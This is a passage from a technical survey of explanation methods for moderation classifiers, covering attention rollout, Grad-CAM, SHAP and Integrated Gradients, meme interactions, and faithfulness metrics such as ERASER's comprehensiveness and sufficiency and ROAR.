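The main objection to DeepLIFT is that its scores depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two small networks that always give the same output but compute it in different steps. For inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. This may not matter much to an auditor studying a single classifier, but it matters more when comparing a classifier with its successor, because the highlights could change even if the classifier's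 outputs did not.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method, also passes the score back layer by layer. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that its basic form reduces to gradient times input in piecewise linear networks, so it has the same problem with saturation in those networks. Sarpong and Commey describe a later version for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. It passes the score back through every component, including attention, and keeps the total the same at each layer.

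### Attention weights and rollout

Each layer of a transformer updates every token's list of numbers by mixing in information from the other tokens. Attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1 for each token, set the proportions. A classifier like BERT usually computes its score from the final list of numbers for a special token at the start of the post, so the simplest attention highlight shows that token's attention weight for each word. The network has already computed these weights, so the highlight requires no extra computation.

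Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot show that a word lowered the score. Standard BERT also has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights, or heads, in each, so whoever produces the highlights has to pick one of the 144 sets or combine them. In the upper layers, the list of numbers representing a token already contains information from the rest of the post, so a high weight on "parents" might reflect information about "gay".

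Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, deal with this mixing by tracing the weights back to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get a table of weights *W*, and then computes

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each token's list that a layer passes on unchanged. Multiplying these tables across the layers gives the total share that reaches the special token from each word. If the special token takes 40% from "parents" in one layer, and "parents" took 50% from "gay" in the layer below, that route carries 20%. Rollout adds up all such routes. A variant called attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, and calculates how much could get through.

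Abnar and Zuidema first tested these methods on a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each method's word scores with the effect of blanking out each word, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They then compared the methods with gradients on a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, which is much closer to a moderation classifier. There the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. Gradients are an imperfect standard, as saturation shows, but correlations this low are little reason to treat rollout as a substitute for them.

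Rollout also ignores the label, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. It would produce the same highlight for every label of a multi-label classifier like toxic-bert. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly interprets rollout as describing how attention spreads information, not exactly how the network's internal numbers change.

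DecompX is designed to fix both faults. Rollout reduces the influence of one token on another to a single number in each layer, which loses information. DecompX instead keeps a list of numbers for each word's share and carries these lists through all the layers and the final step that produces the score. The result is a positive or negative number for each word and each label. In tests on several datasets, Modarressi and colleagues found it consistently more faithful than the gradient and attention methods they compared it with. Its results depend partly on convention, because each layer adds constants that belong to no word, and DecompX divides these among the words by a rule chosen partly because it worked well in preliminary tests.

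### Does attention explain anything?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights mostly do not explain a model's output. They used BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, with a single layer of attention. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste", a plausible explanation for the score. But they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the score at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

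Attention also agreed only weakly with gradients across their datasets. On a 0-to-1 scale of agreement between rankings, the average was 0.45 for tweets about drug side effects and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, the average was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the classification tasks. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the original model mixes information from different words before applying attention, which transformers do far more.

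Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights are weaker evidence than they seem. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, while leaving the rest of the model alone, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also think an explanation need not be the only possible one. They did find the weak agreement between attention and gradients convincing.

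They then ran their own tests. Forcing the model to attend equally to every word hardly hurt its results on news articles, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. In another test, they gave the learned attention weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, the simple model scored 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 when it learned its own and 0.40 with equal weights. It scored 0.50 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On a second medical task, though, those alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

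This is good evidence that attention often picks out words that are useful for the task, but much weaker evidence about how a classifier scored a particular post. An auditor may want to know whether "Muslim" raised the score of one comment, and an attention weight can be informative in general without showing that. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention for this purpose when there are methods designed to measure the importance of inputs. One answer is that attention takes little compute, but so does occlusion for a developer who can run the model freely.

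The argument over attention continues, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports a result in favour of attention. It used attributions from one translation model to help train another to imitate it, and attention maps helped far more than Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. But the experiment fed the maps into the second model's own attention, which probably favoured maps that were already attention weights. Translation also has a natural matching between source words and output words, which toxicity scoring lacks.

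*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) compares highlighting methods on the hate speech dataset HateXplain, partly by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how far the prediction weakens. For an ordinary BERT classifier, attention scored 0.447 and LIME 0.436, so on this measure attention did no worse than a method designed to explain predictions.

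Eilertsen and colleagues then trained one of BERT's attention heads to match human rationales. The overlap between the highlights and the rationales rose from 0.130 to 0.539, while the effect of deleting the highlighted words fell slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417. They describe the new highlights as more faithful, and one result supports this: the highlighted words on their own preserved the prediction better than before. But most of the gain was in plausibility. The training did not force the classifier to base its decisions on the attention head that produces the highlights, and a moderator would probably trust them more than the evidence warrants.

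### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on toxic comments

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to the same moderation classifier. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 0.94, but only 316 of the test comments were toxic, so labeling every comment harmless would have scored 0.92. Its F1 score on toxic comments was 0.62. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments, and 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were harmless.

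Dhara and Sheth report that SHAP concentrated on explicit words such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread its scores over more of the context. They conclude that SHAP is easier to read but may miss context that Integrated Gradients picks up.

The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison rests on selected cases. The SHAP examples are a comment containing the word "moron", which the classifier correctly flagged, and a sarcastic one about Hillary Clinton, which it wrongly flagged. The detailed example for Integrated Gradients is a different comment, which the classifier correctly classified as harmless with a probability of 0.997. Its list of top words includes "away", "war", "to" and "http". A harmless comment has no insults for the scores to concentrate on, so they might have been spread out whichever method produced them.

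The comparison also doesn't show which method is faithful, and Dhara and Sheth acknowledge that they did not measure this. A wide spread of highlights could mean that the classifier used the context or that the method produced noise, while a narrow focus on "moron" could mean that the classifier relied on that word or that SHAP missed the rest. A fairer comparison would run both methods on the same comments for the same label, then delete the words that each ranked highest.

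### Captum and the Language Interpretability Tool

Captum is a free library for models built with PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks in research. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, occlusion and several versions of SHAP among Captum's methods. The library is still actively maintained, and piwheels' *captum* dates version 0.9.0 to 17 April 2026. Captum's DeepLIFT has only the Rescale rule, so it gives all the credit to the smaller input in cases like min(*x*₁, *x*₂). The library dropped its interactive display, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0.

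For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, Captum can also return a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the attribution scores and the total that completeness requires. If the gap is large, a developer using Integrated Gradients should add more points to the path. A gap near zero shows only that the arithmetic is right, because the gap would be just as small with a badly chosen baseline.

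*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIT, an interactive display for exploring text models. Google's PAIR team has since extended it to images and tables and renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool (PAIR, *Learning Interpretability Tool*). LIT can show highlights, generate altered versions of a text and compare two examples, so a developer can swap an identity term and see how the score and the highlight change. PAIR added highlights for large language models in version 1.2. Development seems to have slowed since then. In July 2026 the latest release was still *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (Google, December 2024), so a team that adopts LIT now may have to make it work with newer models itself.

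## Heat maps over images and memes

A colour photograph at a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and no single number means anything to a person. A heat map therefore has to group pixels into regions and estimate how much each region contributed to the score. Researchers developed most of the methods below on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals.

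### Pixel gradients

The simplest heat map colours each pixel by the size of the score's gradient with respect to that pixel. The result is often speckled. SmoothGrad removes some of the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares SmoothGrad with 12 other methods.

A bigger problem for moderation is that such maps can look almost the same whichever label they explain. If a classifier scores nudity and violence separately, a moderator needs a map that differs between the two. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) give the example of a photograph of a dog and a cat. Guided Backpropagation, a cleaned-up version of pixel gradients, produced nearly identical maps for "dog" and "cat". They also showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two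 objects in a photograph each map was for. The workers answered correctly 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, and 61% of the time when it was combined with the paper's own method, Grad-CAM.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM work with regions larger than single pixels. They are designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a pattern appears at each place. The patterns in the last layers are fairly abstract. One feature map might respond to bare skin and another to hospital equipment, though real feature maps rarely match a single concept so neatly.

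Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the older method. It requires a network that averages each of its final feature maps into one number, multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds the results:

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵏᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, *w*ₖ is its weight for the label, and *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. The order of the sums doesn't matter, so one can add up the weighted maps first. Cell (*i*, *j*) of the heat map is then Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ, and the average over all cells is exactly *S*. Networks in the widely used ResNet family already have this design. Others need rebuilding and retraining, and Selvaraju and colleagues measured an error rate of 33.4% for a rebuilt network, compared with 30.4% for the original.

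Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, so it works on other convolutional networks without retraining:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the label's score *y*, before the network squeezes it into a probability, with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
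4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero, *L* = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and responds to bare skin at the top left. The second is [[0, 0], [0, 2]] and responds to hospital equipment at the bottom right. Their weights for the label "nudity" are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

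0.5 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.25 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]

and step 4 turns it into [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]. The heat map has one hot corner. The hospital equipment counted against the label as much as the skin counted for it, but it looks the same as the two empty corners.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. This step makes sense for finding a dog next to a cat, but in moderation, evidence against "nudity" is evidence that the picture is permitted, and a person handling an appeal would want to see it. Reversing the sign of the gradients, which Selvaraju and colleagues also suggest, produces a second map with 0.5 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere, and it would be sensible to show both maps.

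The averaging in step 3 can also mislead. If the gradients for the first feature map were 0 at the top left and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 in the other cells, the weight would still be 0.5 and the top left would still be hot, although a small change there would not affect the score. (This can't happen in the last layer of a ResNet, where every cell of a feature map has the same gradient.)

Software usually rescales each map so that its hottest point is 1, which means the colours don't show how high the image scored. An image that scored 0.51 can look as alarming as one that scored 0.99. Even a photo of food will probably have a red patch in its "nudity" map.

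To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in score with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful, which is fair as a comparison, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. Covering patches is also an imperfect standard, for the same reasons as masking words.

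A weak explanation method can still reveal a major fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hair. The training images were badly skewed, with 78% of the doctors male and 93% of the nurses female. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. This evidence is good because they checked the maps against the training data and then corrected the imbalance.

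### How much a cell covers

In a common ResNet, the last feature maps have 7 rows and 7 columns, so 49 cells cover a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each cell has a single value for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. If the software first resized a 1,920 by 1,080 photograph to 224 by 224, each cell covers about 274 by 154 pixels of the original.

Heat maps rarely look this crude because step 5 smooths the 49 values into soft blobs, but the smoothing adds no information. A raised middle finger or a small swastika on a sleeve could fit inside one cell, and the map could not show whether the network responded to the symbol, the sleeve or the arm. Each cell's value also depends on pixels well outside that cell, so a blob's outline doesn't mark the limits of the area the network used.

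Older networks such as VGG have a 14 by 14 grid, with cells of 16 by 16 pixels. Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by Guided Backpropagation also gives a sharper picture. But the fine detail then comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed between "dog" and "cat", so that detail deserves less trust than the rough location from Grad-CAM.

### Covering parts of the picture

Grad-CAM needs the network's internal activations and gradients. An outsider who can only query the classifier can instead cover parts of the image and rescore it, much like masking words in a text. Occlusion slides a grey square across the picture and records the drop in score at each position. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and hides random combinations of them. RISE hides random areas thousands of times and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in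 which it stayed visible.

A grey square looks unnatural in a photograph, much as a mask token does in a sentence. People who post nude pictures often cover parts of them with bars or blocks, so a classifier trained on such pictures could treat a grey square as a sign of nudity. The score might then rise when the square covers something harmless. Trying several fillers, such as grey, blur and a patch of the surrounding background, would help to catch this.

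Some newer networks also still work well when patches of the image are missing. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that removing a region with a high attribution score barely changes the output of these networks. A small drop may mean only that the rest of the image was enough to produce nearly the same output.

### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which process an image much as BERT processes text. The standard ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch as a token. As in BERT, the model computes its scores from a special token, here called the class token.

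Grad-CAM does not carry over directly to vision transformers, because they have no convolutional feature maps. Someone has to choose which layer to use, which of its internal values to use in place of feature maps, and whether to take gradients from the patches or from the class token. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible combinations for one ViT-B/16. They drew many of the resulting maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. In the last layer, maps based on patch gradients could be nearly blank, because only the class token goes on to the final classification step.

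Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers. For the method, 101 of them (58%) cited only versions designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified adapting the method or cited work that had adapted it. A platform that reports "we used Grad-CAM" on a transformer has therefore revealed very little about how it made the map, and it could have picked the most convincing one out of a hundred. An auditor should ask for the layer, the internal numbers and the source of the gradients.

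Even with those choices fixed, a method that works on one network may fail on another. Nishankar and colleagues ran their 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet images. One test, the Pointing Game, counts a hit when the hottest pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. Because the boxes are large, a random point would hit about 61% of the time. The table gives the share of hits for four methods. Swin-B is a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

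| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM does worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2. *HiLRP* attributes this to the network having no final grid of features to read. Nishankar and colleagues inspected the network's output and found a 7 by 7 grid, like the others, but with values that vary much less from place to place than Swin's. Their explanation is more convincing because it is based on that inspection. Across all eight networks, the average correlation between the rankings of the methods was only 0.35.

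The perfect score on Swin-B also overstates how closely the heat map matches the object. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the heat fell within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM on Swin-B scored 0.51. A random map would score 0.18, and no method they tested this way exceeded 0.60 on any network.

Both tests give a map a higher score for covering the object, so they measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a nudity classifier relied partly on bedroom furniture, a map that correctly marked the bed would score lower for doing so.

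Newer methods try to use the transformer's own structure. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, which keeps the negative values that Grad-CAM discards. For each of the later layers, BiCAM multiplies the attention a patch receives by a number showing whether information from that patch raises or lowers the score. It then adds up the results and colours positive patches red and negative ones blue. For a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for the label "tusker" showed the elephant in red and the zebra in blue, and the map for "zebra" reversed the colours.

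Su and Luo also removed all 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in the reverse order. If the map ranks patches well, the prediction should collapse quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. On ImageNet, the gap between the two cases was 0.38 for BiCAM, 0.37 for the best rival and 0.27 for attention rollout. BiCAM's lead over the best rival is small. The blue regions, which mark negative values, are a better reason to use it in moderation, because they might show that a medical setting lowered a nudity score. Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of tiny changes, so covering a blue region may not necessarily raise the score.

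*DAVE* (2026) and *HiLRP* propose further methods for transformers. Both test them on ImageNet photographs, where the object is usually obvious, so good results there may not carry over to a crowded photograph of a street fight.

### Blurring the regions behind an "unsafe" label

In *Image Safeguarding* (2024), Bethany, Wherry and colleagues used heat maps to decide which parts of unsafe images to hide. They tried to cover as little of each picture as possible, so that moderators would see less disturbing material while investigators could still examine tattoos, landmarks and other details. They trained separate ResNet-50 classifiers for sexually explicit images (98.9% accurate), cyberbullying, such as rude gestures (91.9%), and self-harm (97.6%).

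The procedure computes a heat map, divides the picture into segments by colour and position, and ranks the segments by average heat. It covers the hottest segment and rescores the picture. If the classifier still labels the picture unsafe, the procedure covers the next hottest segment as well, and continues until the label changes or it has covered ten segments. Trying every combination of segments would be far too slow.

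On 585 unsafe images, this changed the label to safe in 81.8% of cases and covered 40.1% of the picture on average.

| Category | Label changed to safe | Average share of picture covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 90.6% | 35.0% |
| Cyberbullying | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Self-harm | 72.8% | 50.1% |

The choice of heat map hardly mattered. Grad-CAM and three related methods had the same success rates, and FullGrad, the method used in the table, beat them only on cyberbullying, by 82.0% to 79.5%. The choice of segmentation method mattered far more. Switching to another common one lowered success on self-harm images from 72.8% to 33.4%. So a study that compares heat maps by blurring regions may mostly be measuring how well the segments fit the objects.

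This is better evidence than a heat map alone, because each success includes a direct check that covering those segments changed the classifier's decision. But covering 40% of a picture changes it drastically, and covering a random 40% might also flip some labels, a comparison the results don't include. The search also never uncovers a segment, so some covered segments may have been irrelevant. Uncovering them one at a time at the end, and leaving uncovered any that don't bring back the unsafe label, would remove some of the irrelevant ones.

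The 81.8% figure counts changed labels, so Bethany and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as accuracy at segmenting only the unsafe regions. If a classifier relied on a face to recognise a sexual image, covering the face could change the label while leaving the rest of the image visible. A platform that wants to protect its moderators would have to ask people whether the covered images are bearable to look at.

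### Keeping enough to preserve the decision

Another approach is to find a region of the image that would be enough for the classifier to make the same decision with everything else removed. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) chooses this region with conformal prediction, which uses a set of past examples to control how often a method fails. The user picks the confidence level, such as 95%.

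The method first computes heat maps for a calibration set of images. For each image, it finds the highest cut-off at which the classifier still gives its original label when only the pixels above the cut-off are kept and the rest are set to a neutral value. It then picks a common cut-off that is at or below the individual cut-offs of about 95% of the calibration images. For a new image, it keeps the pixels above the common cut-off. A variant keeps whole superpixels instead of scattered pixels, which makes the regions easier to read.

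Alkhatib and Lowry prove that if the new image and the calibration images come independently from the same source, the new image's own cut-off will rarely be below the common one. When it isn't, the kept region contains a smaller region that was enough for the label. But keeping more of a picture can change its label, so the kept region can get a different label from the full picture more often than the chosen level suggests. For example, a patch of skin alone might be labelled "unsafe", the same patch with a stethoscope "safe", and the full picture "unsafe".

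Alkhatib and Lowry tested ResNet-50 classifiers on six datasets, including animals, playing cards and flowers. When they used superpixels with FastSHAP, a quick approximation of SHAP, the kept region preserved the label for 93% of the animal pictures and 90.5% of the pet pictures, a little short of 95%. With single pixels, the figures were 86.9% and 87.6%.

A method can also reach the target by keeping almost everything. At 95% confidence with superpixels, FastSHAP kept 24% of the average animal picture but 95% of the average flower picture, while Kernel SHAP kept about 95% or more on every dataset. Higher confidence requires larger regions. For the animals, FastSHAP's region grew from 14% of the picture at 85% confidence to 49% at 99%. A region that covers nearly the whole picture explains almost nothing, so the region's size is useful information.

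The assumption about the source of the images is a problem for moderation because new memes and new ways of evading the rules appear all the time, so a platform would have to keep recalibrating. Another problem is that a yes-or-no classifier will usually label a blank picture "safe", so the region that suffices for a "safe" decision may be empty. The method therefore makes more sense for pictures the classifier flagged.

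A region that is enough to trigger a flag is also different from one whose removal clears the flag. If a photograph shows two guns and either is enough for a violence flag, both must be covered to clear it. The same applies to the two identity terms in "Gay and queer parents welcome".

### Memes

A photograph of a woman and a caption about a new dishwasher can each be harmless but make a sexist joke together. If a platform scores pictures and captions with separate classifiers, the picture and the caption may both pass. A classifier that receives both can catch the joke, but highlighting the picture and the caption separately doesn't show that it flagged the meme because of the pairing.

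Suppose such a classifier gives the meme 0.90, the caption alone 0.10, the picture alone 0.10 and an empty input 0.05. Treating the caption and the picture as two features, SHAP gives each (0.05 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.425. Now take another meme, whose caption and picture are each moderately offensive and score 0.475 alone and 0.90 together. SHAP again gives each feature 0.425, so its scores don't distinguish a meme that is offensive only in combination from one whose parts are each offensive alone.

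The interaction between the halves separates the two cases. It is the score of the whole, minus the scores of the two halves, plus the score of the empty input:

First meme: 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75

Second meme: 0.90 − 0.475 − 0.475 + 0.05 = 0

In the first meme, 0.75 of the total rise of 0.85 comes from the pairing of image and text. Someone with query access can calculate this in four queries, so it is odd to publish only two separate highlights.

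A meme's caption can be hard to remove because it is usually printed on the picture. Researchers often extract the text with software, as *Text or Image?* (2024) does with Google's Vision API, and give the classifier both the text and the picture. If an auditor masks the word "dishwasher" in the extracted text, it may still be visible in the picture. Many image models can recognize written words, so the auditor should paint over it there as well.

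Several studies have asked whether a meme's picture or its text influences hate classifiers more. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (2022) compares the average gradients for pictures and text in several classifiers. It finds slightly larger gradients for the pictures and takes this as a sign that pictures contribute more. This evidence is weak, because gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution, and the paper notes that memes have fewer text features than image features. *Text or Image?* instead computes Shapley values for the caption's tokens and the picture's patches, which measure contribution better. But separate totals for the picture and the text still wouldn't show the effect of pairing them, as in the example above.

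Maps that link words to regions of the picture come closer to explaining a meme's score. In some models, each word of the caption has its own attention weights over the patches of the picture. Wall and colleagues describe how to scale these weights by their gradients to get a separate heat map for each word, so the map for "dishwasher" might highlight the woman. This would at least show that the model connected the two. However, the choice of layer can change the maps a lot, and the technique doesn't work on models like CLIP, which process the picture and the text separately and only compare the results at the end. The 2022 study also found attention heads in one classifier, VisualBERT, that linked words such as "dishwasher" to parts of the picture, but attention alone doesn't show that the link raised the score.

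A more direct test is to change either the picture or the caption and rescore the meme. Some meme datasets include benign confounders, which are versions of a hateful meme with a different picture or caption that makes it harmless. For example, an auditor can put the dishwasher caption over a photograph of a kitchen appliance. If the score stays high, the classifier is probably reacting to the caption alone, whatever its heat map looks like. This test resembles an identity swap and needs only query access.

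Some of what makes a meme offensive lies outside the picture and caption. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (2023) argues that explaining a hateful meme takes social and cultural knowledge as well as the picture and caption. Kanwar, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *What is Beneath Misogyny*, collected 2,130 misogynous memes about kitchens, leadership, work and shopping, and had a language model explain why they were misogynous. Their system gives the model the label before it writes, so its explanation may justify the label without revealing what produced it. A highlight avoids that problem, but someone who doesn't know the stereotype about women and housework could see "dishwasher" and the woman correctly highlighted and still not understand why the meme broke a rule.

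## Testing a highlight by deleting what it marks

If the marked words drove a score, deleting them should lower it, and deleting everything else should leave it roughly unchanged. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into numbers, which have become the usual measures in research on hate speech highlights. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chose for post *x*, and let *r* be the words that the highlight marks. Then

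comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" can mislead, because a score close to zero means the marked words are sufficient. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident without the marked words, which would be unexpected if it had relied on them.

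The invented post "Gay and queer parents welcome" scored 0.80. It scored 0.70 with either identity term masked and 0.10 with both masked. The other words had no effect, so "gay" alone would also score 0.70. Three possible highlights then get these results:

| Marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| "gay" and "queer" | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
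| "parents" | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

Marking only "gay" is sufficient but not comprehensive. That word produces nearly the whole score by itself, but so does the word left unmarked. The opposite can happen with a classifier that gives 1 when a group's name and a hostile verb appear together, and 0 otherwise. If the highlight marks only the verb, the score falls from 1 to 0 both when the verb is deleted and when only the verb is kept. The highlight therefore gets 1 on both measures, which makes it comprehensive but not sufficient. Anyone who reports only one measure will miss one of these failures.

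The test takes only three queries per post, so an outsider can run it on a commercial service.

### How many words to delete

Most methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as marked. DeYoung and colleagues suggest marking as many words as human annotators marked on average. Alternatively, they suggest deleting the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaging the results. That suits long documents better than posts, since 1% of a 23-word post is less than one word.

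Deleting more words usually lowers the score more, whichever words they are, so a comparison is fair only if every highlight marks the same number of words. It should also include a random highlight, because without one it is hard to tell whether a method's result is good. On film reviews, random highlights had an average comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME.

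These measures also depend only on which words rank highest. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all rank the two identity terms highest in the invented post, so all three get a comprehensiveness of 0.70 when the test deletes two words. But occlusion gave each term a score of 0.10, LIME 0.27 and SHAP 0.35. A good result on this test therefore does not show whether the attribution scores are the right size.

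Drops in score can't be compared directly across classifiers, because some give a fairly high score even to a blank post and so have less room to fall. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, adjust for this by dividing the drop from deleting the highlighted words by the drop from blanking the whole post. For the highlight on "gay", this gives 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14.

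### Text unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to these tests is that, like occlusion and LIME, they make the classifier score text that deletions have made unnatural. The sufficiency test can reduce a post to one word. If the score changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unnatural text. Testing a random highlight is only a partial control, because the resulting text may be unnatural in a different way.

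Zhao and Aletras respond by randomly setting some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole words. The probability of keeping each number depends on the word's attribution score *a*, which has to lie between 0 and 1. It is 1 − *a* for soft comprehensiveness and *a* for soft sufficiency. In a BERT-sized model with 768 numbers per word, a word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 77 of them in the comprehensiveness test, and a word with a score of 0.1 keeps about 691. No one has to choose how many words to mark, and the result now depends on the size of the scores.

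They tested this on film reviews, news articles, medical abstracts and reading comprehension by checking how often each measure scored a real highlight above a random one. Ordinary comprehensiveness did so 39.4% of the time and the soft version 52.9%. For sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% and 46.2%. Soft masking is clearly an improvement, but a coin toss would get 50%, so neither version looks dependable enough for judging a single highlight. The measures may be better than these figures suggest, if many of the real highlights were no better than random. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because researchers know the correct highlight only if they planted a shortcut in the classifier themselves.

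Soft masking can also give a perfect score to a highlight that explains nothing. If a highlight gave every word a score of 1, one test would remove the whole post and the other would keep all of it, so the highlight would do perfectly on both. The results therefore depend on how the attribution scores are scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier also still receives inputs unlike anything in its training data. Outsiders can't use the method because they have no access to the embeddings.

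Another way to address this problem is to retrain the classifier on damaged inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Applied to posts, it would delete the highest-ranked words from all the training and test posts, train a new classifier and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new classifier is trained on posts with gaps, the gaps themselves should no longer disrupt its predictions. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it trains five models for each method and each amount of deletion.

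For an audit, the bigger problem is that ROAR tests a different classifier from the one that flagged the posts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes this objection and adds that ROAR cannot distinguish an unfaithful highlight from redundant data. If a method correctly ranked "gay" first and the test deleted it everywhere, the new classifier could learn to rely on "queer" instead. Its accuracy might then hardly fall, which would make the correct highlight look wrong. The 2018 ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone.

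ROAR results can also be misleading. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heat maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the maps' ROAR results. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets. Smooth maps like Grad-CAM's may therefore score better than they should.

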